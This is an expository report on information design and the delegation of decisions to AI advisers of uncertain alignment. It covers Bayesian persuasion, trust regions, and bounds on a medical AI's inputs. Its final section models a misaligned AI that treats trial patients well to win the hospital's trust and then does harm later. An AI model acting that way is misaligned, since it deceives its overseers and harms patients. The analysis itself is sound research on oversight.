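# Repeated information design with a learning AI: when recommendations shape future data

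## Persuasion in one round: the basic model

Information design is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another's choice by controlling what the other learns. The designer can change only the information, and cannot pay, threaten or give orders. When there is a single receiver, economists usually call this Bayesian persuasion, because the receiver knows how the information was produced and uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities based on it. The standard examples are prosecutors, schools and advertisers, and most of the theory concerns a single exchange. A person who consults an AI system repeatedly faces a related problem. Each time, the person decides what data the AI may see, receives a recommendation, acts, and observes the result. The vocabulary and much of the mathematics for this repeated problem come from the one-round model.

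Three roles recur throughout this report. The designer sets the rule for what information is passed on, the adviser issues recommendations, and the receiver gets a signal or recommendation and chooses an action. One party can hold two of these roles. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor is both designer and adviser, and a judge is the receiver.

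### The prosecutor and the judge

A defendant is either guilty or innocent. This unknown fact, on which the payoff of an action depends, is called the state. Before seeing any evidence, the prosecutor and the judge both assign guilt a probability of 0.3, which is their shared prior. The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

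The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Formally, this investigation is a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. He picks the scheme before anyone knows the state, and the judge sees which scheme he picked. He must then report whatever signal comes out, a restriction called commitment.

An investigation that reveals nothing leaves the judge at 0.3, and she always acquits. One that reveals everything produces convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with a test that errs in one direction only. Suppose the signal "convict" comes up for every guilty defendant and for a fraction $q$ of the innocent ones. After that signal, the judge's posterior (her revised probability of guilt) is

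$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{convict}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

This is at least 1/2 exactly when $0.7q \le 0.3$, that is, when $q \le 3/7$. The overall conviction rate, $0.3 + 0.7q$, rises with $q$, so the prosecutor sets $q = 3/7$ and obtains convictions in 60% of cases. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor built the test to get convictions, but she still cannot do better than to convict when the signal is "convict". (At $q = 3/7$ she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor. Otherwise he would choose $q$ slightly below 3/7.) Letting some of the guilty off would only hurt him, because each guilty defendant who draws "convict" adds a conviction and makes the signal more believable, which lets him get more innocent defendants convicted.

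| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0% | none | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | none | 100% |
| Prosecutor's optimum | 60% | 3 in 7 | 70% |

The last column follows from the same arithmetic. Under the prosecutor's optimum, out of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 of the 70 who are innocent. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without an investigation. A receiver can therefore rationally follow advice and still gain nothing from it.

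### Posteriors and the concave envelope

Solving for $q$ directly works because the example is small. For the general case, Kamenica and Gentzkow work with posteriors instead of signals. Any scheme produces a distribution of posteriors, one for each signal, and Bayes' rule requires only that their average, weighted by how often each posterior occurs, equal the prior. They call this Bayes plausibility. In the prosecutor's case, the posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which equals the prior.

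The converse holds too, and it makes the method work. Take any spread that averages to the prior, and let $\tau(\mu_s)$ be the probability of posterior $\mu_s$. The scheme

$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau(\mu_s)}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

produces it, where $\omega$ is the state, $s$ the signal and $\mu_0$ the prior. For an innocent defendant and the signal "convict" this gives $0.5 \times 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7$, as before.

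So the designer can choose a spread of posteriors directly. Let $\hat v(\mu)$ be the designer's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior $\mu$ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, $\hat v$ is 0 below one half and 1 from there on. If the designer splits the prior into two posteriors, the expected payoff is the weighted average of $\hat v$ at those posteriors. On a graph of $\hat v$, this is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points. The highest payoff that any split can achieve is given by the concave envelope of $\hat v$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. The envelope looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The prosecutor's envelope is $2\mu$ up to one half and 1 beyond, so at the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6. Without persuasion he would get $\hat v(0.3) = 0$, so he gains 0.6 from persuasion.

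The designer should reveal nothing if $\hat v$ is concave and everything if it is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants a weighted average of that policy and the lobby's fixed favorite. The lobbyist does best to fund a fully revealing study if the weight on the social optimum exceeds one half, and no study if it is below one half. This result does not depend on how extreme the lobby's favorite is.

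Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, notes that one can read the solution off a drawing only when there are two or three states. He also traces the technique to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They wanted to know how much a player reveals by acting on secret knowledge in a game that is repeated forever, so the central tool of one-round persuasion came from the study of repeated games.

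### Why recommendations are enough

Signals take many forms, such as lab reports, risk scores or paragraphs of text, but to find out what a designer can achieve, we only need to consider signals that name an action. We can replace every signal after which the receiver would choose action $a$ with the message "choose $a$". The receiver then knows only that one of those signals occurred. But $a$ was the best choice after each of them, so it is also the best choice on average across them. The receiver therefore takes the same actions in the same states with the same probabilities, and both sides' expected payoffs don't change. Game theorists call this a revelation argument.

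The receiver must still want to follow the recommendation. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this obedience and state it for any number of receivers. For one receiver with payoff $u$ and no information of her own, the obedience constraint reads

$$\sum_{\omega} \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a \mid \omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega) - u(a',\omega)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every recommended } a \text{ and every alternative } a'.$$

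Dividing the weights by the total probability of the recommendation $a$ gives the receiver's posterior. The inequality then means that, given the recommendation, no other action has a higher expected payoff. For "convict", the inequality is $0.3 - 0.7q \ge 0$, which gives the same bound as before, $q \le 3/7$.

These inequalities are linear in the scheme $\pi$, so finding the best scheme is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem with good algorithms. The same form appears in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), where the state is a string of bits, the receiver scores a point for each bit guessed correctly, and the sender scores a point for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1. With a single bit, this is the prosecutor's problem.

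The receiver's own information limits what the designer can do. Bergemann and Morris show this with a government that wants a firm to invest regardless of the state. The good and bad states are equally likely, and the firm gains 0.55 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad one. If the firm has no information of its own, the government can get it to always invest in the good state and to invest 55% of the time in the bad one. Giving the firm a private hint about the state that is right 60% of the time changes nothing, because the hint alone would never lead the firm to invest. But sufficiently accurate hints shrink the range of outcomes the government can bring about, and the government cannot influence a firm that already knows the state.

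### Cheap talk and delegation

If the prosecutor learns the state first and can then send any message he likes, the situation is cheap talk. In the classic analysis, Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the better-informed side reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The prosecutor does worse than that, because if some message led to conviction, he would send it for every defendant. The message would then carry no information, and the judge would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit. Kamenica and Lin's *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) compares the conviction rates, which are zero under cheap talk, 30% if the prosecutor can commit only to tests without a random element, and 60% with full commitment.

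Their main theorem generalizes the comparison. Outside knife-edge cases, the sender benefits from commitment exactly when the best committed scheme involves randomizing. With two actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of possible preference pairs. It also has no value when the two sides want the same thing, since the sender can tell the truth and be believed, or when they want opposite things, since the sender can do no better than reveal nothing.

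Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who, like the prosecutor, care only about the action and not about the state. Without commitment, such a sender will use two different messages only if both give the same payoff, so only flat lines between points of the graph are available. These lines produce the quasiconcave envelope, and its distance below the concave envelope is the value of commitment. For the prosecutor's step function, no flat line passes over 0.3 at a height above zero, so commitment is worth the whole 0.6 to him. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study partial commitment by letting the sender tamper with the report with some probability. They show that a rise in that probability can make the sender's payoff drop abruptly, and that it can also leave the receiver better off.

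Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that full commitment is a strong assumption, and defend it case by case. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Schools publish grading policies, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Even where the sender cannot commit, the payoff under commitment is an upper bound on what the sender could gain from any form of communication.

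In persuasion, the principal (the party with the power to set limits) restricts what the agent knows but not what the agent chooses, whereas in delegation the agent already knows the state and the principal restricts the choices. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) gives an example in which the two lead to different decisions. An agent wants to match a state that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If told only whether the state is above or below 1/3, the agent picks the midpoint of that range, which is 1/6 or 2/3. An agent who sees the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3 picks whichever is nearer and so switches at 5/12, which means the decisions differ for states between 1/3 and 5/12. The paper nevertheless proves that, under fairly general conditions, every problem of one kind has an equivalent problem of the other kind with the roles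 of states and decisions swapped, so solving one solves both. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate a decision to a better-informed agent, instead of asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

### The repeated loop

Someone who consults an AI over many rounds goes through the same steps each time:

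1. The decision-maker chooses what information the AI gets.
2. The AI issues a recommendation.
3. The decision-maker acts, following the recommendation or not.
4. An outcome occurs, and the decision-maker sees some or all of it.
5. The decision-maker revises what the AI will get next time.

Unlike in the basic model, the decision-maker here is both designer and receiver, and the AI is the adviser. The prosecutor blurs the evidence to sway someone else, whereas a decision-maker withholds data because the AI may not share the decision-maker's aims. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), for example, the designer limits which patient attributes an AI sees. In other models of the loop, a platform designs what its users see, or an AI is the receiver.

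Four assumptions of the one-round model are harder to maintain in this loop. One is that both sides share a known prior. The prosecutor's optimal scheme is very sensitive to that prior. If the judge's prior were 0.29 instead of 0.3 and he still recommended convicting 3/7 of innocent defendants, her posterior after "convict" would be about 0.488, so she would acquit everyone and his conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. Kamenica reports a result by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara that, for a broad class of receivers, a designer almost always gains from some scheme even when the priors differ. But the designer still needs to know what the receiver believes to design that scheme. A person who starts to use a new AI system may have no settled probability that it is reliable, let alone one that both sides share.

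Commitment is also doubtful because no court rule binds an AI to a published signaling scheme, and the decision-maker usually sees the recommendation without the rule that produced it. The AI is therefore closer to the cheap-talk prosecutor than to the committed one. The decision-maker's own commitment is doubtful too, since step 5 is meant to change the information rule once outcomes come in.

The judge also rules only once, so the obedience constraint compares payoffs within a single case. A receiver who returns next round might refuse good advice today to get better information tomorrow, or try an action that looks worse because its outcome would be instructive. The formula has no term for either motive. Bergemann and Morris list a static setting among the conditions for their revelation argument. A similar problem arises when the adviser also acts in later rounds, because a misaligned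 AI could give good advice for a while to gain access to more data.

Finally, the judge's verdict does not affect the 0.3, the next defendant, or what anyone knows about defendants in general. In the loop, advice affects which facts are ever discovered. If a hospital follows an AI's recommendation to leave a group of patients untreated, it will not find out how they would have done with treatment. If the recommendation was wrong, the next round's data will lack the evidence against it.

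## Choosing once what an AI of unknown alignment may see

A hospital that consults an AI about whom to treat has to decide which patient data to give it. Detailed records help an AI find the patients who will benefit from a treatment, but they also help a hostile AI find those the treatment will harm. Fudenberg and Liang study the case where the hospital makes this decision only once. The hospital is the designer because it controls what the AI sees, and it also carries out the treatments. The AI is the adviser and picks the patients.

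### The model and its two safeguards

The designer earns 1 for each patient whom the treatment helps, loses 1 for each patient whom it harms, and gets 0 for each patient left untreated. Patients fall into groups, such as age brackets. The designer knows each group's success rate $p$, the share of its members whom the treatment would help, from past data. Without an AI, the designer does best to treat everyone in groups where $p$ is above one half and no one in the others.

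The AI gets further inputs, such as genomic markers, scans or doctors' notes. It knows how these inputs relate to treatment success, and the designer does not. The designer has two safeguards:

- **Bounds on the inputs.** The designer picks inputs with a floor and a ceiling. Whatever pattern the AI finds in them, the success rate among patients who share that pattern lies between the two. A floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 leave the inputs unrestricted, and if both equal $p$, the inputs reveal nothing.
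- **A fixed treatment rate.** The designer sets the share $r$ of each group that will get the treatment, and the AI chooses only who fills the quota. A hospital can count treatments more easily than it can check whether each one was right. US regulators of hiring and lending watch selection and approval rates by group for similar reasons.

The AI either maximizes the designer's payoff or minimizes it. The designer does not know which, or how informative the inputs are within the bounds. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the inputs favor the AI's goal as much as the bounds permit. The best case is therefore an aligned AI with the most helpful inputs possible, and the worst case is a misaligned AI with the most harmful ones. The designer maximizes $\eta$ times the worst-case payoff plus $1-\eta$ times the best-case payoff, where $\eta$ can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned.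 The designer commits to both safeguards at the start and never revises them. Fudenberg and Liang leave a version with learning from outcomes to future work.

### A group in which 40% would benefit

We can see what the fixed rate does by first considering the model without it. In Fudenberg and Liang's September 2025 version, the AI reports how the inputs relate to treatment success, and the designer treats wherever the reported success rate is at least one half. Suppose 40% of a group would benefit from treatment, and the AI's only input is a yes-or-no attribute that these patients have and the others don't. An aligned AI reports this, the designer treats only the patients who would benefit, and the average payoff is 0.4.

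A misaligned AI can report that nobody with the attribute would benefit and that two thirds of the other patients would. The designer cannot catch the lie, because the other patients make up 60% of the total, and two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known success rate. So the designer treats those patients, harms all of them, and gets −0.6.

If the designer fixes the treatment rate at 40%, a misaligned AI can still ensure that every treated patient is harmed, but it can harm no more than 40% of the group. The worst case rises to −0.4 and the best case stays at 0.4. Fudenberg and Liang show that, in general, a suitable fixed rate lets the designer match or improve on any pair of best and worst cases available through reports.

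Fixing the treatment rate does not by itself make the gamble more favorable. With unrestricted inputs and any rate $r$ up to 0.4, an aligned AI treats only patients who benefit and earns $r$, while a misaligned AI treats only patients who don't and loses $r$. The designer's objective is then $r(1-2\eta)$, so the designer should set the rate to 0.4 if $\eta$ is below one half and treat no one if it is above one half. In groups with high success rates, letting the AI choose whom to treat also lowers the worst case by as much as it raises the best case. If 70% would benefit, treating everyone yields 0.4, while letting the AI choose which 70% to treat yields 0.7 if it is aligned and 0.1 if it is misaligned.

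### Why bounding the inputs improves the exchange

Suppose the designer of the 40% group picks inputs with a floor of 1/4 and a ceiling of 1. The AI may still be able to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but in any set of patients it can single out, at least a quarter would benefit. The designer still gains 1 for each patient an aligned AI treats. A misaligned AI now has to help one patient for every three it harms, so the designer loses only 1/2 per treated patient. Each unit of gain from an aligned AI therefore comes with half a unit of loss from a misaligned one. With a ceiling of 1 and a floor of $\tau$, that loss is $1-2\tau$.

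In return, the AI can reach fewer patients. If a share $r$ of the group is certain to benefit and everyone else benefits at the floor rate, the two must average out to the known success rate:

$$r + (1-r)\tau = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For $p = 0.4$ and $\tau = 1/4$, this gives $r = 0.2$. The best case is 0.2 and the worst case is −0.1. With unrestricted inputs and the same treatment rate, the best case would also be 0.2, but the worst case would be −0.2.

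The improvement comes from the bounds being lopsided. Making the AI less informed across the board wouldn't help. With a floor of 1/4 and a ceiling of 3/4, each treated patient would bring either 1/2 or −1/2, and the exchange would be one for one again. The designer wants inputs that can clearly show who will benefit but not who will be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang's example is ablation, a procedure for irregular heartbeat. Some patterns of episodes might be strong evidence that a patient needs it, while no pattern is decisive evidence that a patient doesn't. In groups where most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone and the AI looks for exceptions, so the designer leaves the floor at 0 and lowers the ceiling instead.

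A higher floor makes each treatment safer but allows fewer of them, so there is a best floor in between. For a group with $p$ below one half, the designer's objective is

$$\frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau}\Bigl[(1-\eta) - \eta(1-2\tau)\Bigr] \;=\; \frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau} - 2\eta(p-\tau).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives $(1-\tau)^2 = (1-p)/2\eta$. For a group with a success rate of 0.3 and a designer with $\eta = 0.6$, the best floor is $1-\sqrt{0.7/1.2}$, or about 0.236, and the corresponding treatment rate is about 0.084.

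| Design for $p = 0.3$, $\eta = 0.6$ | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted inputs | 0.300 | 0.300 | −0.300 | −0.060 |
| Floor of 0.236 | 0.084 | 0.084 | −0.044 | 0.007 |

The September 2025 version proves the formula for the floor only for success rates up to 1/3. The June 2026 version extends the same formula to every rate below one half and gives a mirror-image formula for rates above one half.

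In a group of 1,000 patients, the designer would treat about 84. If the AI is aligned, all of them benefit. If it is misaligned, about 20 benefit and 64 are worse off. The weighted gain is only 0.007, and it depends on the floor being real. If the hospital is wrong and its inputs can isolate patients who would not benefit, the same treatment rate has a worst case of −0.084 and a weighted payoff of about −0.017. The gain disappears once the true floor drops below 1/6.

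Fudenberg and Liang assume that designers have a rich enough supply of inputs to choose any bounds they like. This is the model's most demanding assumption, because the designer must know how little the inputs could reveal about harm without knowing how the inputs relate to outcomes. Fudenberg and Liang list deriving the bounds from actual data as an open problem.

### Which groups to delegate first

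The floor cannot exceed the group's own success rate, which limits the protection it can give. With a floor just below $p$, a misaligned AI loses the designer about $1-2p$ per treated patient, and an aligned one gains 1. Delegating is worthwhile only if $1-\eta$ exceeds $\eta(1-2p)$, that is, if $\eta$ is below $1/(2(1-p))$. For groups with $p$ above one half, the cutoff is $1/(2p)$. Both cutoffs fall as the success rate moves away from one half, so the designer should first delegate the groups whose success rates are closest to one half.

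Fudenberg and Liang illustrate the rule with three age groups. The cutoffs in the last column follow from the formulas.

| Age group | Success rate | Distance from 1/2 | Delegate if $\eta$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

All three cutoffs are above one half. With unrestricted inputs, a designer with $\eta$ above one half would not delegate any of the groups. Applying the rule requires only the groups' success rates. If a harmful treatment does more harm than a successful one does good, the threshold moves above one half and the ranking changes with it.

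The September 2025 version reached a different conclusion because it did not fix treatment rates. The designer could then limit the damage only by limiting how many patients the inputs identified. Fudenberg and Liang therefore advised revealing attributes that identify rare segments with a high need for treatment, and pooling everyone else. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will risk mistreating 10%, the AI should get an attribute that only 10% of patients have.

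This protection was weaker for groups with success rates between 1/3 and 2/3. In the 40% group, once more than 20% of patients have the attribute, a misaligned AI can get the designer to treat everyone who lacks it, and each further unit of gain comes with two units of loss. As $\eta$ rose, the designer first switched to rarer attributes in these middle groups, starting with the groups whose success rates were farthest from one half. If there were no limits on how informative the attributes could be, the designer then shut the AI out of every group at once when $\eta$ passed one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's April 2026 version, which already has fixed treatment rates, the designer shuts the AI out of one group at a time.

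### Limiting the response instead of the inputs

Often a decision-maker cannot choose what an AI knows, only how to respond to its advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies this case, where nobody designs the information. The adviser is an AI that reports a probability for each state, and the receiver is a person with some private information. With probability $\alpha$, which corresponds to $1-\eta$, the AI reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it may send any report, and the receiver prepares for the most damaging one.

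Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal way of responding is equivalent to using a trust region, a set of reports that the receiver takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the receiver replaces it with a belief on the region's boundary and acts on that belief. With two states, the region is an interval around the prior, and the receiver clips extreme reports to the nearer end. If the receiver took extreme reports at face value, a misaligned AI would send only extreme reports.

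Their example is a doctor who decides whether a patient needs more tests. The AI has read the X-ray and the doctor has interviewed the patient. Both errors are equally costly, and before anyone looks at the evidence, every belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each of them. The lower end of the trust region is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

for $\alpha$ above one half, and the upper end is its mirror image. If the AI is aligned with probability 0.75, the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance of illness and the doctor's own evidence points to 30%. At face value, the two combine to 89% and she would order tests. She uses 64% instead of 95%, gets 43%, and doesn't. Even if the AI is aligned with probability 0.99, she treats every report above 92% as 92%.

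The doctor doesn't have to commit to this rule, at least when there are finitely many possible reports and private signals. A misaligned AI's best strategy is to mix false extreme reports with the true ones in a proportion such that, when she sees an extreme report, her updated belief by Bayes' rule is exactly at the boundary. Dworczak and Smolin add that she should never share her own evidence with the AI, because doing so could only help a misaligned AI choose its lies.

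The probability of alignment needed to make an AI worth consulting depends on the number of states. With two states, it must exceed one half. With $N$ equally likely states and an AI that knows the true one, it need only exceed $1/N$. To make the report "state 1" worthless, a misaligned AI has to send it in every other state as often as an aligned AI sends it in state 1. It has to do the same for every other report, and with many states it would have to lie more often than it can.

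When the receiver has only two actions and no private information, the trust region is all or nothing. The 30% treatment group fits this case if the AI knows who would benefit. A receiver who follows every recommendation gains 0.3 if the AI is aligned and loses 0.7 if it is not, so she should follow the AI only if it is aligned with probability above 0.7. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a fixed treatment rate lowers this threshold to 0.5, and a floor on the inputs lowers it to about 0.29. The last two figures assume that an aligned AI's inputs are as helpful as the bounds allow.

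### When the AI controls the information

In the bit-guessing model of *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the AI is both designer and adviser, and its goal is to get a person, the receiver, to guess 1 as often as possible. Since she knows the AI's signaling scheme and can ignore its signals, she never does worse on average than by guessing from the prior. The paper also proves that her score is at most 3/2 times what she would get from the prior alone.

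Each guess of 1 gives the AI a point, but gives the person a point only if the bit is 1. The sum of their expected scores therefore cannot exceed the number of bits plus the expected number of 1s, so a higher score for the AI lowers the most she can score. The AI can score well by drawing a decoy string from the prior and showing her both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever either string has a 1, the real bit has at least an even chance of being 1, so she is willing to guess 1. The AI's best scheme scores at least as high, which leaves her at most $(n+R_0)/2$, where $n$ is the number of bits and $R_0$ is her expected score from the prior alone. Since $R_0$ is at least $n/2$, her score is at most $\frac{3}{2}R_0$.

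She may gain much less than the bound allows. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing from the AI, just as the judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. In the paper's six-bit example, correlations between the bits raise her score from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of about 1.26. The highest attainable ratio is somewhere between 1.26 and 1.5, but nobody has determined where.

The person in this model cannot lose by listening, but only because the AI commits to a known scheme. Fudenberg and Liang's designer, by contrast, can end up at −0.4 instead of 0.

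### AIs that are neither friend nor foe

An AI might care partly about the designer's payoff and partly about something else. If the other objective is the opposite of the designer's, allowing for such mixtures changes nothing, because an AI that puts weight $\lambda$ on the designer's payoff $u$ and $1-\lambda$ on $-u$ maximizes $(2\lambda-1)u$. It picks the same patients as an aligned AI if $\lambda$ is above one half and as a misaligned AI if $\lambda$ is below one half.

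Now suppose the AI has an unrelated goal, such as filling the quota with the patients who bring in the most revenue, where revenue has nothing to do with who benefits. The treated patients then benefit at the group's average rate. In the design for $p = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.6$, the designer loses 0.033, about three quarters of the 0.044 lost with a hostile AI. The worst-case figure is still an upper bound on the loss. But a designer who takes $\eta$ to be the probability of a hostile AI, leaving out indifferent ones, will delegate too much.

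*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as a matter of degree. In its model, a person decides whether to let an AI act for her while unsure of both its beliefs and its values. For her to delegate every possible decision, she would have to agree with how the AI ranks every pair of actions if she learned exactly what it believes and wants. Delegating particular kinds of decision requires much less, because an AI's greater accuracy or better options can make up for some misalignment.

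Herrmann and colleagues give an example with bets on rain. The person thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will believe either 60% or 40%, and she is convinced that it is far too cautious, so that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Whatever the odds, she expects to do at least as well by letting the AI decide. Yet if a bet that pays 1 if it rains is priced at 0.90, an AI that believes 60% declines it, while she would have accepted had she known the AI's belief. So she can sensibly delegate all such bets without agreeing with every choice. Because the AI shares her values here, the example shows only that she can tolerate differences in belief. For differences in values, they compare expected payoffs over the problems she is likely to face. They also point out that an AI with more options may run into different problems, including worse ones. Fudenberg and Liang's designer also delegates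 selectively, delegating the 18–39 group and keeping the over-75s, but does so to limit harm.

### Separating a hostile AI from a hostile Nature

Fudenberg and Liang's worst case combines a misaligned AI with the most harmful inputs, and their best case combines an aligned AI with the most helpful ones. In practice, an AI's alignment and the usefulness of its inputs can vary separately, since a scan may be uninformative whoever reads it. An appendix to the September 2025 version considers the mixed cases for groups with success rates below 1/3, when the AI reports and the designer decides. If Nature is hostile and the AI is aligned, the inputs are useless, the AI reports this, and the designer treats no one. If Nature is friendly and the AI is misaligned, the inputs are useful, but the most damaging thing the AI can do is report that they are useless. The payoff is 0 in both cases.

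The June 2026 version leaves this separation open, but the payoffs under a fixed rate are easy to work out when the inputs are unrestricted. The AI has to fill the quota even when the inputs are useless. In a group with a success rate of 0.3, each patient treated without useful information lowers the designer's payoff by 0.4 on average. In the table, $q$ is the share of patients that the attribute singles out, or the fixed treatment rate.

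| Success rate of 0.3 | AI reports, designer decides | Fixed treatment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, friendly Nature | $q$ | $q$ |
| Aligned AI, hostile Nature | 0 | $-0.4q$ |
| Misaligned AI, friendly Nature | 0 | $-0.4q$ |
| Misaligned AI, hostile Nature | $-q$ | $-q$ |

Suppose the AI and Nature are each hostile with probability 0.4. If one is hostile exactly when the other is, the expected payoff is $0.6q - 0.4q = 0.2q$ under either design. If they are independent, the payoff is still $0.2q$ when the designer decides on the basis of a report, but it falls to $0.008q$ under a fixed treatment rate, because the two cases in which only one is hostile have a combined probability of 0.48. With a fixed rate, assuming that a hostile AI always comes with a hostile Nature therefore makes delegation look better than it is, even though the assumption sounds cautious. Replacing the fixed rate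 with a maximum would recover about half of the lost value, since an aligned AI with useless inputs could then stay below the maximum.

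## Learning from outcomes whether the AI can be relied on

A hospital that consults an AI more than once can judge it by how the treated patients fared. Fudenberg and Liang point out that delegating early produces evidence about the AI's alignment, but a misaligned AI can do harm while that evidence comes in. How much the hospital gains depends on whether the AI's objective includes what happens after the trial.

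As in the single-round model, the hospital is the designer and carries out the treatments, and the AI is the adviser. But the hospital now sees how the treated patients do before deciding how much to delegate in the next round.

### A trial round before the main one

Fudenberg and Liang's payoffs are enough to construct a two-round version, which they do not work out themselves. In this example, treatment would help 30% of the patients in a group, the AI's inputs are unrestricted, and the AI is misaligned with probability 0.6. The second round brings new patients with the same success rate. The hospital observes the outcome of every treated patient and multiplies second-round payoffs by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

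In a single round, the hospital should not delegate to this AI, because treating a share $r \le 0.3$ of the group would result in an average loss of $0.2r$.

Suppose first that a misaligned AI does harm whenever it can. Any trial then reveals which kind of AI the hospital has, because an aligned AI with such good inputs never picks a patient whom the treatment harms. A trial at rate $r_1$ costs $0.2r_1$ on average. With probability 0.4 the trial patients do well, and the hospital treats 30% of the second group and gains 0.3. Otherwise it shuts the AI out and gets nothing. The total is

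$$0.4 \times 0.3\,\delta - 0.2\,r_1 = 0.12\,\delta - 0.2\,r_1,$$

which approaches $0.12\delta$ as the trial shrinks. A single patient would be enough.

But this requires a misaligned AI to give itself away for the sake of harming one patient. If it wants to minimize the hospital's payoff over both rounds, it may do better to treat the trial patients well and wait. If it harms the trial patients, the hospital loses $r_1$ and shuts it out. (Harming only some of them makes no sense, since one is enough to expose it.) If it helps them, the hospital gains $r_1$, and if the hospital then delegates, it loses 0.3 in the second round. An AI that could count on the hospital's trust would therefore behave well if

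$$0.3\,\delta - r_1 > r_1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r_1 < 0.15\,\delta.$$

In a trial below that rate, a misaligned AI cannot always behave well. Good conduct would then be no evidence of alignment, the probability of alignment would stay at 0.4, and the hospital would not delegate. Nor can it always do harm, because good conduct would then prove alignment and be worth faking. In equilibrium it behaves well with a probability $m$ that makes the hospital indifferent about delegating, which happens when the probability of alignment after good conduct is one half:

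$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6\,m} = \frac12, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac23.$$

The hospital in turn delegates after good conduct with probability $r_1/0.15\delta$, which leaves the misaligned AI indifferent between helping and harming the trial patients.

The second round now adds nothing to the hospital's expected payoff, because the AI is then equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and the gains and losses cancel, so the whole payoff comes from the trial. Trial patients do well if the AI is aligned (probability 0.4) or if it is misaligned but behaves (probability $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$), and they are harmed with probability 0.2. The hospital's expected payoff is $0.8r_1 - 0.2r_1 = 0.6r_1$, which rises with the size of the trial.

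Above $0.15\delta$, a misaligned AI prefers to do harm at once, and the hospital's payoff is again $0.12\delta - 0.2r_1$, which falls as the trial grows. The two lines meet at $r_1 = 0.15\delta$, so this is the best trial rate and gives the hospital a payoff of $0.09\delta$.

| Trial rate ($\delta = 1$) | Payoff if a misaligned AI always harms | Payoff if it values later influence |
|---|---|---|
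| 0.01 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

In a group of 1,000 patients with no discounting, the best trial treats 150 people, half as many as would benefit. Very small trials, which looked best at first, now have almost no value. Still, 0.09 is far more than the 0.007 that the best single-round design with restricted inputs achieved in the same group.

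The hospital would gain nothing by promising a second-round rate in advance, because the misaligned AI's aims are the exact opposite of the hospital's and it already does as much harm as it can under any plan. If the hospital committed to treating a share $r_2$ after a clean trial, a misaligned AI would wait whenever $\delta r_2 > 2r_1$. The best plan would still be $r_1 = 0.15\delta$ and $r_2 = 0.3$, with the same payoff of $0.09\delta$.

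In this example, the hospital does better against a less patient AI. If a misaligned AI discounts the second round by $\delta_A < \delta$, a trial just above $0.15\delta_A$ is enough to make it reveal its misalignment, and the hospital earns about $0.12\delta - 0.03\delta_A$. Among AIs no more patient than the hospital, the hospital therefore earns least against one that weighs the future as heavily as it does.

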